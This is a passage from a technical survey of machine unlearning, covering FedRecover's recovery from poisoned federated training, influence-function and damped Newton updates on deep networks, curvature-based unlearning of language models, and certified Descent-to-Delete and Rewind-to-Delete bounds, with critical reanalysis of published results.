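FedRecover's experiments used small networks and four datasets: two of simple images, one of shopping records, and one of movement data from the phones of 30 people. The image networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious.

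After an attack meant to ruin accuracy on MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, the recovered models misclassified 5% to 8% of test images, depending on how the server combined the updates. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, used nearly the same set-up and reported errors of 5% to 7% for full retraining. They also replayed the saved updates without correcting for curvature, which gave an error of 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

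With 40 malicious clients, a backdoor attack succeeded every time on the original model. FedRecover and retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%, and FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work on average. FedRecover's test error also stayed close to that of retraining for the other numbers of malicious clients that Cao and colleagues tried. The saving should stay steady too, because the schedule is fixed and most of the exact rounds take place however many clients leave.

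The saving fell when the clients' data differed more from one another. Estimated updates then exceeded the threshold more often after the accuracy attack, so the server had to request a larger number of exact updates.

### Which safeguards carry the result

The next table shows the results when Cao and colleagues switched off one safeguard at a time. Warm-up is missing because the method cannot start without it. Purchase is the dataset of shopping records, with 100 classes.

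| Version of FedRecover | Test error, MNIST | Work saved, MNIST | Test error, Purchase | Work saved, Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without periodic correction | 37% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
| Without abnormality fixing | 26% | 89% | 14% | 88% |
| Without final tuning | 9% | 88% | 18% | 86% |
| With all safeguards | 7% | 88% | 13% | 86% |

Periodic correction mattered most on both datasets. On MNIST, abnormality fixing came second. It reduced the error from 26% to 7% with only about 20 extra exact updates per client in 2,000 rounds, which lowered the saving by about one percentage point. A few very bad estimates must therefore have caused most of the error. On Purchase, final tuning mattered more than abnormality fixing.

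The two main safeguards also depend on each other. Without periodic correction, the fixed schedule on MNIST has only 25 exact rounds and would save almost 99%. The measured saving was 93%, so abnormality fixing must have triggered more than 100 additional updates per client. Outdated pairs produced many more abnormal estimates, and fixing them individually was not enough to recover the model.

Exact updates alone were not enough either. When the researchers dropped the estimates and kept only the exact rounds, the MNIST error rose to between 52% and 67%. But this version trained for about 222 rounds instead of 2,000, at the same very small step size of 0.0003, so it may have stopped too early. Cao and colleagues do not report a run with larger steps in those 222 rounds, which would have been a tougher comparison.

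### Attacks on the exact rounds, and later methods

The exact rounds also let attackers interfere with the recovery if some malicious clients escape detection, because the server will request exact updates from them as well. Wang and colleagues designed an attack, BadUnlearn, in which these clients send updates that steer the recovered model back towards the poisoned one. They found that it could defeat existing methods.

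The defence UnlearnGuard keeps the L-BFGS estimates but compares each one with the same client's saved updates from recent rounds. It accepts an estimate only if the estimate is no farther from any of these updates than the two most distant ones are from each other. Otherwise the client computes an exact update. This test keeps the replay close to the original run, so after a large removal even a correct update might differ enough to fail.

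A second version is meant to check the direction of an estimate, but the condition in the paper sets an upper limit on the similarity between the estimate and the saved updates, so an estimate that points the opposite way would pass. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound as Cao and colleagues, again assuming strong convexity and bounded errors, and test only on MNIST.

Other recent methods still build on the same estimates. *PDLRecover* (2025) uses a separate L-BFGS estimate for each client in a privacy-preserving, decentralised setting. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a recovery scheme that adds an adaptive correction because accumulated approximation errors can degrade the model.

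### Tests by other groups

Two tests of FedRecover, both by researchers proposing a rival method, gave less favourable results than the original experiments. In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) simulated 20 clients, of which 10%, 25% or 50% were malicious, and trained without momentum. They describe FedRecover's loss curve as unstable, with "frequent extreme values". Each recovery round also took longer than a round of retraining, at 2.67 seconds against 1.47 on MNIST and 15.14 against 12.14 on CIFAR-10. However, training lasted only 40 rounds, and 26 of them would have been exact under FedRecover's default settings, so the estimates could save little work.

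In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on MNIST with momentum, a common technique that adds a share of the previous steps to each new one. Six of their 20 clients were malicious. After an attack meant to lower accuracy, the poisoned model classified 70.4% of test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for FedRecover's model and 97.8% for the retrained model. Two older recovery methods that use no Hessian estimates reached 95.3% and 93.6%.

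FedRecover also took almost twice as long as retraining, 790 seconds against 406. At the default settings, about 42 of the 200 rounds were exact. An exact round took two seconds, so an estimated round must have taken more than four on average. This may be acceptable when the server has spare capacity and the aim is to reduce the work done on clients' phones, but it does not reduce the total amount of computation.

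Zhao and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on the removed clients' data. It succeeded in 58.2% of cases against FedRecover and 48.3% against the retrained model, compared with 50% for random guessing. The recovered model seems to retain some trace of the removed data, possibly because the honest clients' saved updates were computed from a model that the malicious clients had helped to train.

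Momentum may not be the cause of the lower accuracy, because this test also used a larger step size and had each client pass over its data five times per round. After several passes, an update is a sum of gradients from different points rather than the gradient at a single point. A single Hessian multiplied by the difference between the two models then approximates the change in the update less accurately. The same applies when a client's update includes momentum.

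A replay could handle momentum or the optimiser Adam by first estimating the plain gradient and then applying the optimiser's update formula to it. Small errors in the estimate might matter more with Adam, because it divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's recent size. Where gradients are small, a tiny absolute error can therefore change the step considerably.

The evidence does not cover the way large networks are usually trained. There is no known independent test of DeltaGrad on a larger, fully trained network, or of either method with Adam. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared DeltaGrad with other methods only on linear models. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, which is much larger than their MNIST model, but did not run FedRecover on it.

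## Newton and influence updates on deep networks

Newton steps and influence estimates don't require a log of the training run, but multiplying a gradient by an inverse Hessian gives a sensible update only if the loss has positive curvature in every direction. The penalty guarantees this in the convex models above, but not in neural networks.

### The curvature of a trained network

Sagun, Evci and colleagues computed the Hessian eigenvalues of small trained networks in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017). Most eigenvalues were close to zero, a few were much larger, and some were slightly negative. Most are near zero because these networks have more parameters than they need, so many changes to the parameters barely affect the predictions. A negative eigenvalue means training stopped at a point that is not a minimum.

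In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rises as a network gets deeper. They also trained a small network without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and its Hessian had an eigenvalue of zero and therefore no inverse. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) estimated a largest eigenvalue of about 12 for a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Their weight decay of 0.0005 raises every eigenvalue by 0.0005, far too little to make an eigenvalue of −0.1 positive.

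### What damping repairs and what it changes

Suppose a network has only three directions, in which the retain-set loss has curvatures of 10, 0.001 and −0.1. The negative gradient of this loss has components of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 in the same directions. A Newton step divides each component by the corresponding curvature. Damping first adds a constant λ, here 0.2, to every curvature.

| Curvature | Gradient component | Undamped step | Step with damping of 0.2 |
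|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.05 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The undamped step is 100 times as long in the flat direction as in the steep one, although the gradient is 100 times smaller. The long step is accurate only if the curvature stays at 0.001 over a distance of 10, which is unlikely in a network. In the direction with negative curvature, the undamped step goes uphill, towards the top of a parabola that opens downward.

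Damping shortens the long step, but it reverses the uphill step only if λ is greater than 0.1, the size of the negative curvature. With λ = 0.05, the curvature becomes −0.05 and the step is −0.2, which is still uphill and twice as long as without damping. With λ = 0.11, the curvature becomes 0.01 and the step is 1, which is downhill but ten times as long as without damping.

Damping also changes the update's target to a compromise between the retrained model and the old model, which learned from the forget set. This is because the damped step minimises the quadratic approximation of the retain-set loss plus (λ/2)‖d‖², where d is the change from the old parameters. In a direction with curvature e, the damped step covers a fraction e/(e + λ) of the undamped step, which is 98% in the steep direction and 0.5% in the flat one.

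If the flat direction is a parabola, a single damped step misses 99.5% of the change that retraining would make there. This is hard to detect from the retain-set loss, because the missing distance of 9.95 raises it by only 0.05. Repeated damped steps would eventually cover the distance, but the first half would take 139 steps. Weight decay does not cause this mismatch, because it pulls the weights towards zero in both the original training and retraining.

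### Approximating the Hessian of a large network

A computer can multiply a Hessian by a vector for about the cost of a few gradients, without ever forming the matrix. Iterative methods use such products to find the vector x for which Hx equals a given vector v. One of them, LiSSA, starts from x = v and repeats

x ← v + (I − H/c)x,

where I is the identity matrix and c is a constant at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. The final x, divided by c, approximates the inverse Hessian times v. Each round usually takes its Hessian from a small random sample of the data, which makes the result noisy.

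Flat directions also converge slowly. In a direction with curvature e, the recursion recovers a share 1 − (1 − e/c)^(s+1) of the exact answer after s rounds. With c = 10 and 1,000 rounds, this is about 10% in the example's flat direction, so stopping early acts like extra damping. The recursion diverges in the direction with negative curvature, and the step is longer than 2,000 after 1,000 rounds. With damping of 0.2, the recursion converges in all three directions.

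The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. This removes all negative eigenvalues, and the approximation is worst on data the network fits badly. Suppose a one-parameter network outputs w², the target is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. At w = 1, the true curvature is −2, while the Gauss-Newton value is 4. At w = 2, where the fit is perfect, both are 16.

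Kronecker-factored approximations, known as K-FAC, simplify the Gauss-Newton matrix further. They describe each layer by two small matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they store two million numbers instead of a trillion. K-FAC discards the interactions between layers and treats the inputs and the output gradients as statistically independent. A variant, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one.

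A diagonal approximation of the Hessian keeps one number per parameter and discards the interactions between parameters. Suppose two parameters each have a curvature of 1, with an interaction term of 0.9. If both should move by the same amount in the same direction, the diagonal step is 1.9 times as long as it should be. If they should move by the same amount in opposite directions, it covers only 10% of the distance.

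### Influence estimates compared with retraining

Basu and colleagues tested the influence estimate on networks by removing one training point at a time. For each removal, they predicted the change in the loss at a test point, then retrained the network to measure the actual change. They compared the ranking of the predicted changes with that of the actual ones.

Basu and colleagues could compute the exact Hessian on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. For a network with one layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. A poor Hessian approximation cannot explain these failures, because the Hessian was exact. When they replaced the exact inverse with a stochastic estimate, the correlation fell only slightly further, with the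 largest drops in the deeper networks.

They then used image networks trained with weight decay. The table gives rank correlations over the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence, for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
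| LeNet, 44,000 parameters | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

For comparison, Koh and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 for logistic regression, even when they removed whole groups. Weight decay did not always improve the networks' correlations. For the highest-loss image on CIFAR-10, training without weight decay lowered LeNet's correlation from 0.69 to 0.09 but raised ResNet18's from 0.42 to 0.69.

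A single image is 0.002% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the estimate can fail at the smallest possible removal. But the effect of one image may also be too small to measure. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Two more passes through the full training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one training image. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups instead.

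In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated such tests, starting with models that meet the convexity assumption. They concluded that the validation procedure may cause some of the apparent fragility.

### What the estimates compute instead

In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues split the gap between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

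| Part of the gap | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The estimate starts from the old parameters, while retraining starts from new random ones |
| Proximity | Damping holds the parameters near the old ones |
| Non-convergence | The formula assumes that the original training reached a minimum |
| Linearisation | The formula extends the initial effect of down-weighting a point along a straight line |
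| Solver | The iterative method does not find the exact inverse-Hessian product |

Warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the gap between influence estimates and retraining without the removed point. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates are often a good approximation to what they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the parameters that raise the loss on the removed point while keeping both the network's outputs on the training data and its parameters close to their old values.

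That is useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, but unlearning aims to match a retrained network, which does not start from the original parameters and need not end up near them. In the three-direction example, staying near the original parameters alone causes a gap of 9.95 in the flat direction, and inverting the damped Hessian more accurately would not reduce it.

### Whether better Hessians close the gap

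Closer Hessian approximations can still improve influence scores. In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), they did so consistently on a controlled classification task. Most of the error from Kronecker factoring came from wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC re-estimates. The study concerns tracing predictions back to training data and does not test whether an updated network matches a retrained one.

Several recent unlearning methods reduce the computation spent on the Hessian instead of improving its accuracy. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, drop the Hessian. They argue that removing a point has about the same effect as adding an imaginary point with the opposite gradient, and they learn that point with a gradient step. This amounts to gradient ascent on the removed data, which assumes the same curvature in every direction. Since such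 a step can erase too much, they add a correction from the retained data and limit the size of gradients during the original training.

Liu and colleagues also criticise L-CODEC, an earlier method that saves computation by updating only selected parameters. They report that a logistic regression on MNIST loses more than 10% of its accuracy when L-CODEC removes 0.5% of the training data. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so convexity alone doesn't guarantee that a Hessian approximation will preserve accuracy.

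Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, reuse the step for one removed point when a similar point has to go. They report an 82-fold speed-up over ordinary influence updates. Their formula multiplies the first step by

(α + 1)/(1 − s),

where α is the correlation between the two inputs and s measures the first point's influence on itself. If the second point is an exact duplicate, α is 1, and for small s the second step is twice as long as the first. In a large dataset with a nearly quadratic loss, the two steps should be about equal. If the points are unrelated, α is 0, yet the formula still repeats the whole first step. The extra 1 appears because the derivation uses the Hessian of the whole dataset where the second point's own Hessian belongs.

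Thakur and colleagues also assume that the damping is far smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If that eigenvalue is zero or negative, no positive damping satisfies this condition.

*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the model's owner no longer has the retain set. It works with linear classifiers and linear approximations of networks. The method perturbs the parameters at random, records how the loss on the forget set changes, and searches for a retain-set Hessian that would explain these changes, assuming that the retain-set loss changes by a similar amount.

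For a quadratic loss and many perturbations, however, the solution is the Hessian of the forget set. This Hessian can replace the retain-set Hessian only if the loss has the same curvature on both sets, after adjusting for their sizes. That is plausible for a large random removal, but not if all of a lender's customers with one unusual type of loan leave.

### A certificate for a damped Newton step

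Zhang, Dong and colleagues certify a damped Newton step without assuming convexity. They require a smooth loss with a Lipschitz Hessian, and damping λ greater than the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. They also keep the length of the parameter vector at or below a limit C, both in the original training and in retraining. With an exact inverse, the distance between the updated and the retrained parameters is then at most

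2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the retain-set Hessian at the old parameters.

This bound does not depend on the size of the forget set, so it is the same for one removed point as for half the data. This is because the proof bounds the distance between the old and retrained parameters by 2C, since each has norm at most C. But that 2C bound already holds before any update. The bound after the update is smaller only if λ_min exceeds MC, which would require a strongly curved minimum. For a network with flat or downward directions, the guarantee is worse after the update than if the parameters were left alone.

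Zhang and colleagues compared the bound with the measured distance for the convolutional network AllCNN on CIFAR-10, with C = 20. Their values include an extra term for the approximate inverse.

| Damping | Published bound | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.515 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.184 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.172 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 26.169 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.169 |

They conclude that damping greatly lowers the bound and slightly lowers the actual error. But stronger damping also shrinks the step towards zero, so the last row shows nearly the distance between the original and the retrained network. With less damping the distance was slightly larger, which means the update never brought the parameters closer to the retrained ones. Two perpendicular vectors of length 20 are about 28 apart, so a distance of 26 suggests retraining found a largely unrelated solution.

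The published bounds are also too low. Zhang and colleagues later corrected the term for the approximate inverse, but the values in the table still use the old formula. With the correction, the bound would level off near 2,700 instead of 44. The bound without damping is finite only because the calculation assumes a positive smallest eigenvalue, which is 0.1, judging by the figures.

### The noise and the removal of 1,000 images

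The certificate requires noise proportional to the bound. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues first chose noise that preserved accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter for the MNIST network and 0.001 for two larger networks. They then calculated the certificate, which gave ε between 100 and 5,000 for δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, the probability of a given result may differ between unlearning and retraining by a factor of more than 10⁴³, and δ = 1 sets no limit on the difference.

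Even these values are uncertain. The Lipschitz constants of a network are hard to find, so the researchers set them to 1. On MNIST they used damping of 1, although the theorem requires damping above the measured value of 12. They argue that weaker damping only makes the bound larger, but any Hessian eigenvalue below −1 stays negative after damping. Their noise formula applies only to ε below 1. They note that a larger ε requires additional noise, and by the conversion given earlier, ε = 1,000 at δ = 0.1 requires about ten times as much as the formula gives.

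They removed 1,000 random images from each dataset, between 1.4% and 2% of the training data. The table gives accuracy on the removed images, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Original | Retrained | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 88.0% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the only dataset where the original and retrained networks clearly differed, the update reduced the difference by about 3%. On MNIST and SVHN it reduced the difference by more than half, but the differences there were close in size to the variation between runs, so noise may have caused part of the reduction.

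A membership inference attack was right in 78.0% of cases for the updated CIFAR-10 network and 79.8% for the retrained one. The researchers had trained the attack on retrained networks, so it worked best there. The lower accuracy on the updated network therefore doesn't mean that the update forgot more than retraining did.

The update was more than ten times faster than retraining. On the MNIST network, the approximate inverse was 470 times faster to compute than an exact one. Zhang and colleagues also removed 10,000 SVHN images, about 14% of the training set, in ten rounds. The network stayed accurate, and the gradient of the retain-set loss shrank with each round. But each round is also an optimisation step on the retained data, and they did not compare the result with a retrained network.

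### Removals that change the class balance

Guo and Cao tested the same damped step on removals concentrated in a few classes. In one example, images from two of the ten classes were 99 times as likely to enter the forget set as images from the other eight. They list 8,000 removed images in their settings, which is 13% of the MNIST training set and 16% of CIFAR-10's.

Guo and Cao propose repeated damped steps with a limit on the length of each. After every step, the method compares the actual fall in the loss with the fall that the quadratic approximation predicted. It rejects the step and halves the limit if the loss fell by less than a tenth of the predicted amount, and doubles the limit if the loss fell by at least nine-tenths of that amount. The table shows how far test accuracy fell below the retrained network's and how long each update took.

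| Dataset and network | Gap, single step | Gap, repeated steps | Time, single step | Time, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers | 4.2 points | 1.4 points | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 9.3 points | 3.2 points | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 11.2 points | 4.1 points | 105 s | 355 s |

Repeated steps reduced the gap by roughly two-thirds and took about 3.4 times as long as a single step, though still less time than retraining. Each method was compared with its own retrained network, and on CIFAR-10 the one for the single step was 1.6 points more accurate, which accounts for part of the difference between the methods. On MNIST, the two methods had nearly the same results under a membership inference attack, whose success differed from that on the retrained network by 0.9 points for the single step and 0.8 for repeated steps.

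The gap grew as the removal shifted the class balance further. Guo and Cao state that when they removed up to 10,000 images at random, the number removed made virtually no difference. However, their table for these removals lists only the tiny shifts in class balance, not accuracy.

Their proof requires damping to make the loss strongly convex everywhere the steps go. It then bounds the distance from the updated weights to the minimum of a loss that includes the damping as a penalty on the weights. For CIFAR-10 this penalty was 20, compared with a weight decay of 0.0005 in training, so that minimum can be far from the retrained network.

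The guaranteed progress is also slow. With the acceptance threshold of 0.1, ten steps reduce the distance bound by at most 41%, even with the best possible condition number of 1. With a condition number of 10, the reduction is at most 5%. The proof therefore does little to explain the better accuracy, which is an experimental result.

### Curvature-based unlearning of language models

For language models, researchers have turned the single influence update into many small steps. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) builds on an earlier method that uses Sophia, an optimiser with a diagonal curvature estimate. The gradient difference training objective raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. SIMU adds a search for the neurons that contribute most to the answers in the forget set. In the feed-forward layers it updates only these neurons, but it also updates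 the attention layers.

Sophia's curvature estimate is a running average of squared gradients, so it is never negative. But the objective subtracts the forget-set loss, so wherever that loss curves upward, the subtracted term curves downward. Sophia divides by the estimate and caps every entry of the step. Where the estimate is small, the cap sets the length of the step instead of the curvature.

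Agarwal and colleagues tested two models on two benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, and LUME contains creative texts, made-up personal details and real documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the forget set, then on the retain set. "First-order" is gradient difference alone, and "second-order" adds the curvature estimate.

| Forget set | Model | Original | First-order | Second-order | SIMU |
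|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 400 examples | LLaMA2-7B | 85 / 86 | 73 / 77 | 10 / 72 | 20 / 78 |
| TOFU, 400 examples | OLMo-1B | 78 / 79 | 27 / 63 | 23 / 78 | 10 / 76 |
| LUME, 1,094 examples | LLaMA2-7B | 80 / 77 | 20 / 45 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 71 |
| LUME, 1,094 examples | OLMo-1B | 87 / 86 | 37 / 73 | 0 / 85 | 0 / 85 |

In most cases, the runs with the curvature estimate showed much more forgetting than the first-order runs, but the estimate was not the only difference between them. The first-order runs also used a λ of 0.3 instead of 2, and for OLMo-1B on LUME the length of training differed too. Each benchmark has a forget set of only one size, and the two benchmarks test different material, so the table cannot show how removing more data affects the result.

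SIMU restricts the update to selected neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, it selected about 1% of the neurons in these layers and preserved more of the retained knowledge than the unrestricted method. In OLMo-1B, it selected 70% to 90%, and its results were closer to those of the unrestricted method. Agarwal and colleagues present the restriction as a way to limit errors from the Hessian approximation, but they do not measure those errors.

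They also do not compare any model with a retrained one, although TOFU makes this fairly easy because its authors are invented and only the fine-tuning on their profiles has to be repeated. A retrained model would probably answer questions about a removed author fluently but wrongly. In the examples from LUME, SIMU's OLMo-1B answered questions from the forget set by repeating the digits "16", and the second-order method repeated the word "his". On TOFU, SIMU lowered a membership inference score for LLaMA2-7B from 0.79 to 0.24. If 0.5 means random guessing, as is usual for such scores, an attacker could reverse the guesses and still tell which examples the model had been made to forget.

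## Guarantees for neural networks that avoid the Hessian

Damped Newton certificates need so much damping that the update hardly changes the network's weights. Other methods take ordinary gradient steps on the retain set and add noise, so they never invert a Hessian. Their proofs still have to bound the distance between the unlearned model and the retrained one, which is much harder without strong convexity.

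### Descending from the trained model

Descent-to-Delete (Neel et al., 2020) handles each deletion request by running K steps of gradient descent on the retain set, starting from the current parameters, and then adding Gaussian noise. The proof uses strong convexity to limit how far one deletion can move the minimum and to ensure that each step multiplies the distance to the new minimum by at most c = (L − µ)/(L + µ).

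Suppose the parameters lie within a distance e of the minimum when a request arrives. As long as the dataset keeps at least half of its original size, one deletion moves the minimum by at most 4G/(µn). After K steps the distance is at most cᴷ(e + 4G/(µn)). Over any number of requests it then stays below

(4G/(µn)) · cᴷ/(1 − cᴷ).

Each update here also shrinks the errors left by earlier ones, whereas in certified removal the residuals add up until the owner has to retrain. The lender could delete half of its customers one at a time, or continue indefinitely if new customers replace them.

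With µ = 0.1 and L = 0.35, ten steps per deletion keep the lender's parameters within 0.000011 of the minimum. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this requires noise with σ of about 0.00011. Retraining to the same precision would take up to 26 steps. With µ = 0.001, ten steps guarantee only that the parameters are within 4.8 of the minimum, and σ would have to be 47. Reducing σ to 0.00011 would take about 1,300 steps per deletion.

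If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty. The owner then also has to keep the noiseless parameters secret, because the next update starts from them.

### How a gap between two runs changes

Suppose two runs take a gradient step on the same loss from different points. The new gap between them is the old gap minus the step size η times the difference between their gradients. If the loss is strongly convex and η is suitable, each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ηµ, so the runs move closer together. A step can widen the gap by a factor of up to 1 + ηL if the loss is only smooth.

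These factors compound with each step. Over 100 steps, a gap shrinks to 37% of its size when ηµ = 0.01, but it can grow about 13,800-fold when ηL = 0.1.

Continuing gradient descent from a trained network therefore does not guarantee that it ends up close to the retrained network. The two networks may lie near different minima, in which case any number of steps on the retain set might not bring them together.

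### Rewinding to a shared starting point

*Rewind-to-Delete* relies on a shared starting point instead of a shared minimum. If the original training took T steps, the owner loads the checkpoint saved after T − K steps, runs the last K steps again on the retain set, and adds noise. If no checkpoint exists, the owner can reconstruct one by solving the gradient steps backwards. The solution is unique when the step size η is below 1/L.

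To see why this limits the distance, compare the original run with a retraining run from the same initial parameters. At any point, the average gradient over all the data differs from the average over the retain set by at most 2rG/n, if no single gradient is ever longer than G. Each of the first T − K steps therefore adds at most 2ηrG/n to the gap and multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 + ηL. During the last K steps both runs use the retain set, so nothing new is added, but the gap can still expand. The total is at most

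(2rG/(Ln)) · [(1 + ηL)ᵀ − (1 + ηL)ᴷ].

*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) gives the bound in this form, and the original paper has a slightly larger version. The bound requires a smooth loss and bounded gradients but not convexity. It is zero when K equals T, because the owner has then retrained from scratch.

The table gives the bound for a 100-step run after removing 1% of the data, with G = 1 and L = 1. The first column shows the bound that the same argument gives for a strongly convex loss with µ = 0.1.

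| Steps repeated, K | Strongly convex, η = 0.1 | Smooth only, η = 0.1 | Smooth only, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 276 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 0.048 | 273 | 0.021 |
| 90 | 0.0077 | 169 | 0.0051 |
| 99 | 0.0007 | 25 | 0.0005 |

In the middle column, repeating half of the training lowers the bound by less than 1%, and repeating 99 of the 100 steps still leaves it at 25. An early difference has the most steps to grow, so the bound becomes small only when almost all of the training is repeated.

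The last column looks much better, but a run with these values can move the parameters by at most 1 in total. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a bound of 0.021 requires noise with σ of about 0.1. For a network with 11 million parameters, the noise vector would have a length of about 340, far larger than any change the network could have learned in those 100 steps.

The bound grows roughly in proportion to the removal fraction. Under the original formula, removing 20% instead of 1% makes the bound about 26 times larger in the last column at K = 50.

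### Removing the data of whole users

The experiments in *Rewind-to-Delete* remove only 1% to 2% of the data, but all of it comes from a few people, as in a real deletion request. In one task, a network with three hidden layers predicts from intake measurements whether a patient will stay in hospital for more than a week. In the other, a ResNet-18 trained on 100 people classifies celebrities in photographs as male or female.

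The researchers fixed σ at 0.01 in the main comparison instead of deriving it from a chosen ε. When they calculated certificates, they estimated L and G from samples, so the true constants could be larger. They also trained on large batches, although the theorem covers only gradients over the full dataset.

The table shows the results for the photographs. Performance is the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the AUC of a membership inference attack.

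| Model | Retained people | Removed people | Test set | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.984 | not reported |
| 7–10% of steps repeated | 0.961 | 0.924 | 0.948 | 0.56 |
| 36–37% repeated | 0.968 | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.52 |
| 74% repeated | 0.971 | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.53 |
| Retrained, no noise | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.50 |

*Rewind-to-Delete* counts a larger fall in performance on the removed people as better unlearning. But with all three versions, performance on those people fell further than it did with retraining. Noise probably explains much of this, because performance also fell on the people who stayed, and the retrained model had no noise. On the hospital data, retraining lowered the AUC for the removed patients only from 0.7451 to 0.7447, so comparing performance there is almost useless for measuring unlearning.

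Unlearning takes a fraction K/T of the steps that retraining takes, which is less than a tenth in the second row and about three-quarters in the fourth.

### What random batches add to the noise

Networks are usually trained on random batches, so two runs can differ by chance as well as because of the deletion. To extend both methods to this case, Mu and Klabjan imagine the two runs drawing batches that overlap as much as possible. This gives a bound on the average distance between the runs, but not on the distance in every case.

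Mu and Klabjan turn an average distance into a certificate with Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. For rewinding, the noise must therefore be 1/δ times as large as it would be for a guaranteed distance of the same size, a factor of 100,000 at δ = 0.00001. For descending on a strongly convex loss, they can bound the average squared distance, which reduces the factor to 1/√δ, or about 316. The certificate also becomes (ε, 2δ).

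Rewinding with random batches is certified for non-convex losses too, but the bound still grows exponentially with the number of steps. For convex losses, the bound grows only in proportion to T − K if the parameters stay within a bounded region. For strongly convex losses, the number of steps to repeat stays limited no matter how long the original training lasted.

However, the published formula for the strongly convex case is too small because it contains an extra factor of η. In the example of 10,000 coin flips, removing 2,000 ones moves the minimum by 0.125. With η = 0.01 and parameters between 0 and 1, the formula limits the distance between the old and the retrained model after long training to only 0.004. The argument behind the formula supports a bound of 4rG(γᴷ − γᵀ)/(µn), with γ = √(1 − ηµ), so the limit on the number of repeated steps still holds.

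The certificate for descending covers only strongly convex losses and removal fractions below 1/(6B + 1). The constant B describes how much larger squared batch gradients are than the squared full gradient. B is at least 1 here, so the limit is at most about 14%. Part of the bound remains no matter how many steps the owner takes, because random batches keep the parameters moving around the minimum.

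Mu and Klabjan compared both methods without noise on the same hospital and celebrity data. On the hospital data, rewinding moved the network away from the original and towards the retrained one. Descending moved it away from both and improved performance on all the data, including the removed patients. On the celebrity photographs, descending hardly moved the network, and taking many steps lowered test performance. Rewinding lowered performance on the removed people but barely changed the network's distance from the retrained one.

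These results also concern the "fine-tuning" baseline in most unlearning papers, which is descent with random batches. A new method can beat this baseline simply because the baseline stalls.

### One stored vector for every training point

Instead of repeating training steps after a request, an owner can calculate in advance how each point affected the training. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, do this for every point z by tracking an estimated gap a between the original run and a run without z. At each training step they update it by

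a ← (I − ηH)a,

where H is the Hessian of the current batch, and if the batch contains z, they add (η/b)∇f(w, z), where b is the batch size. The first part carries the existing gap forward and the second adds the effect of leaving z out.

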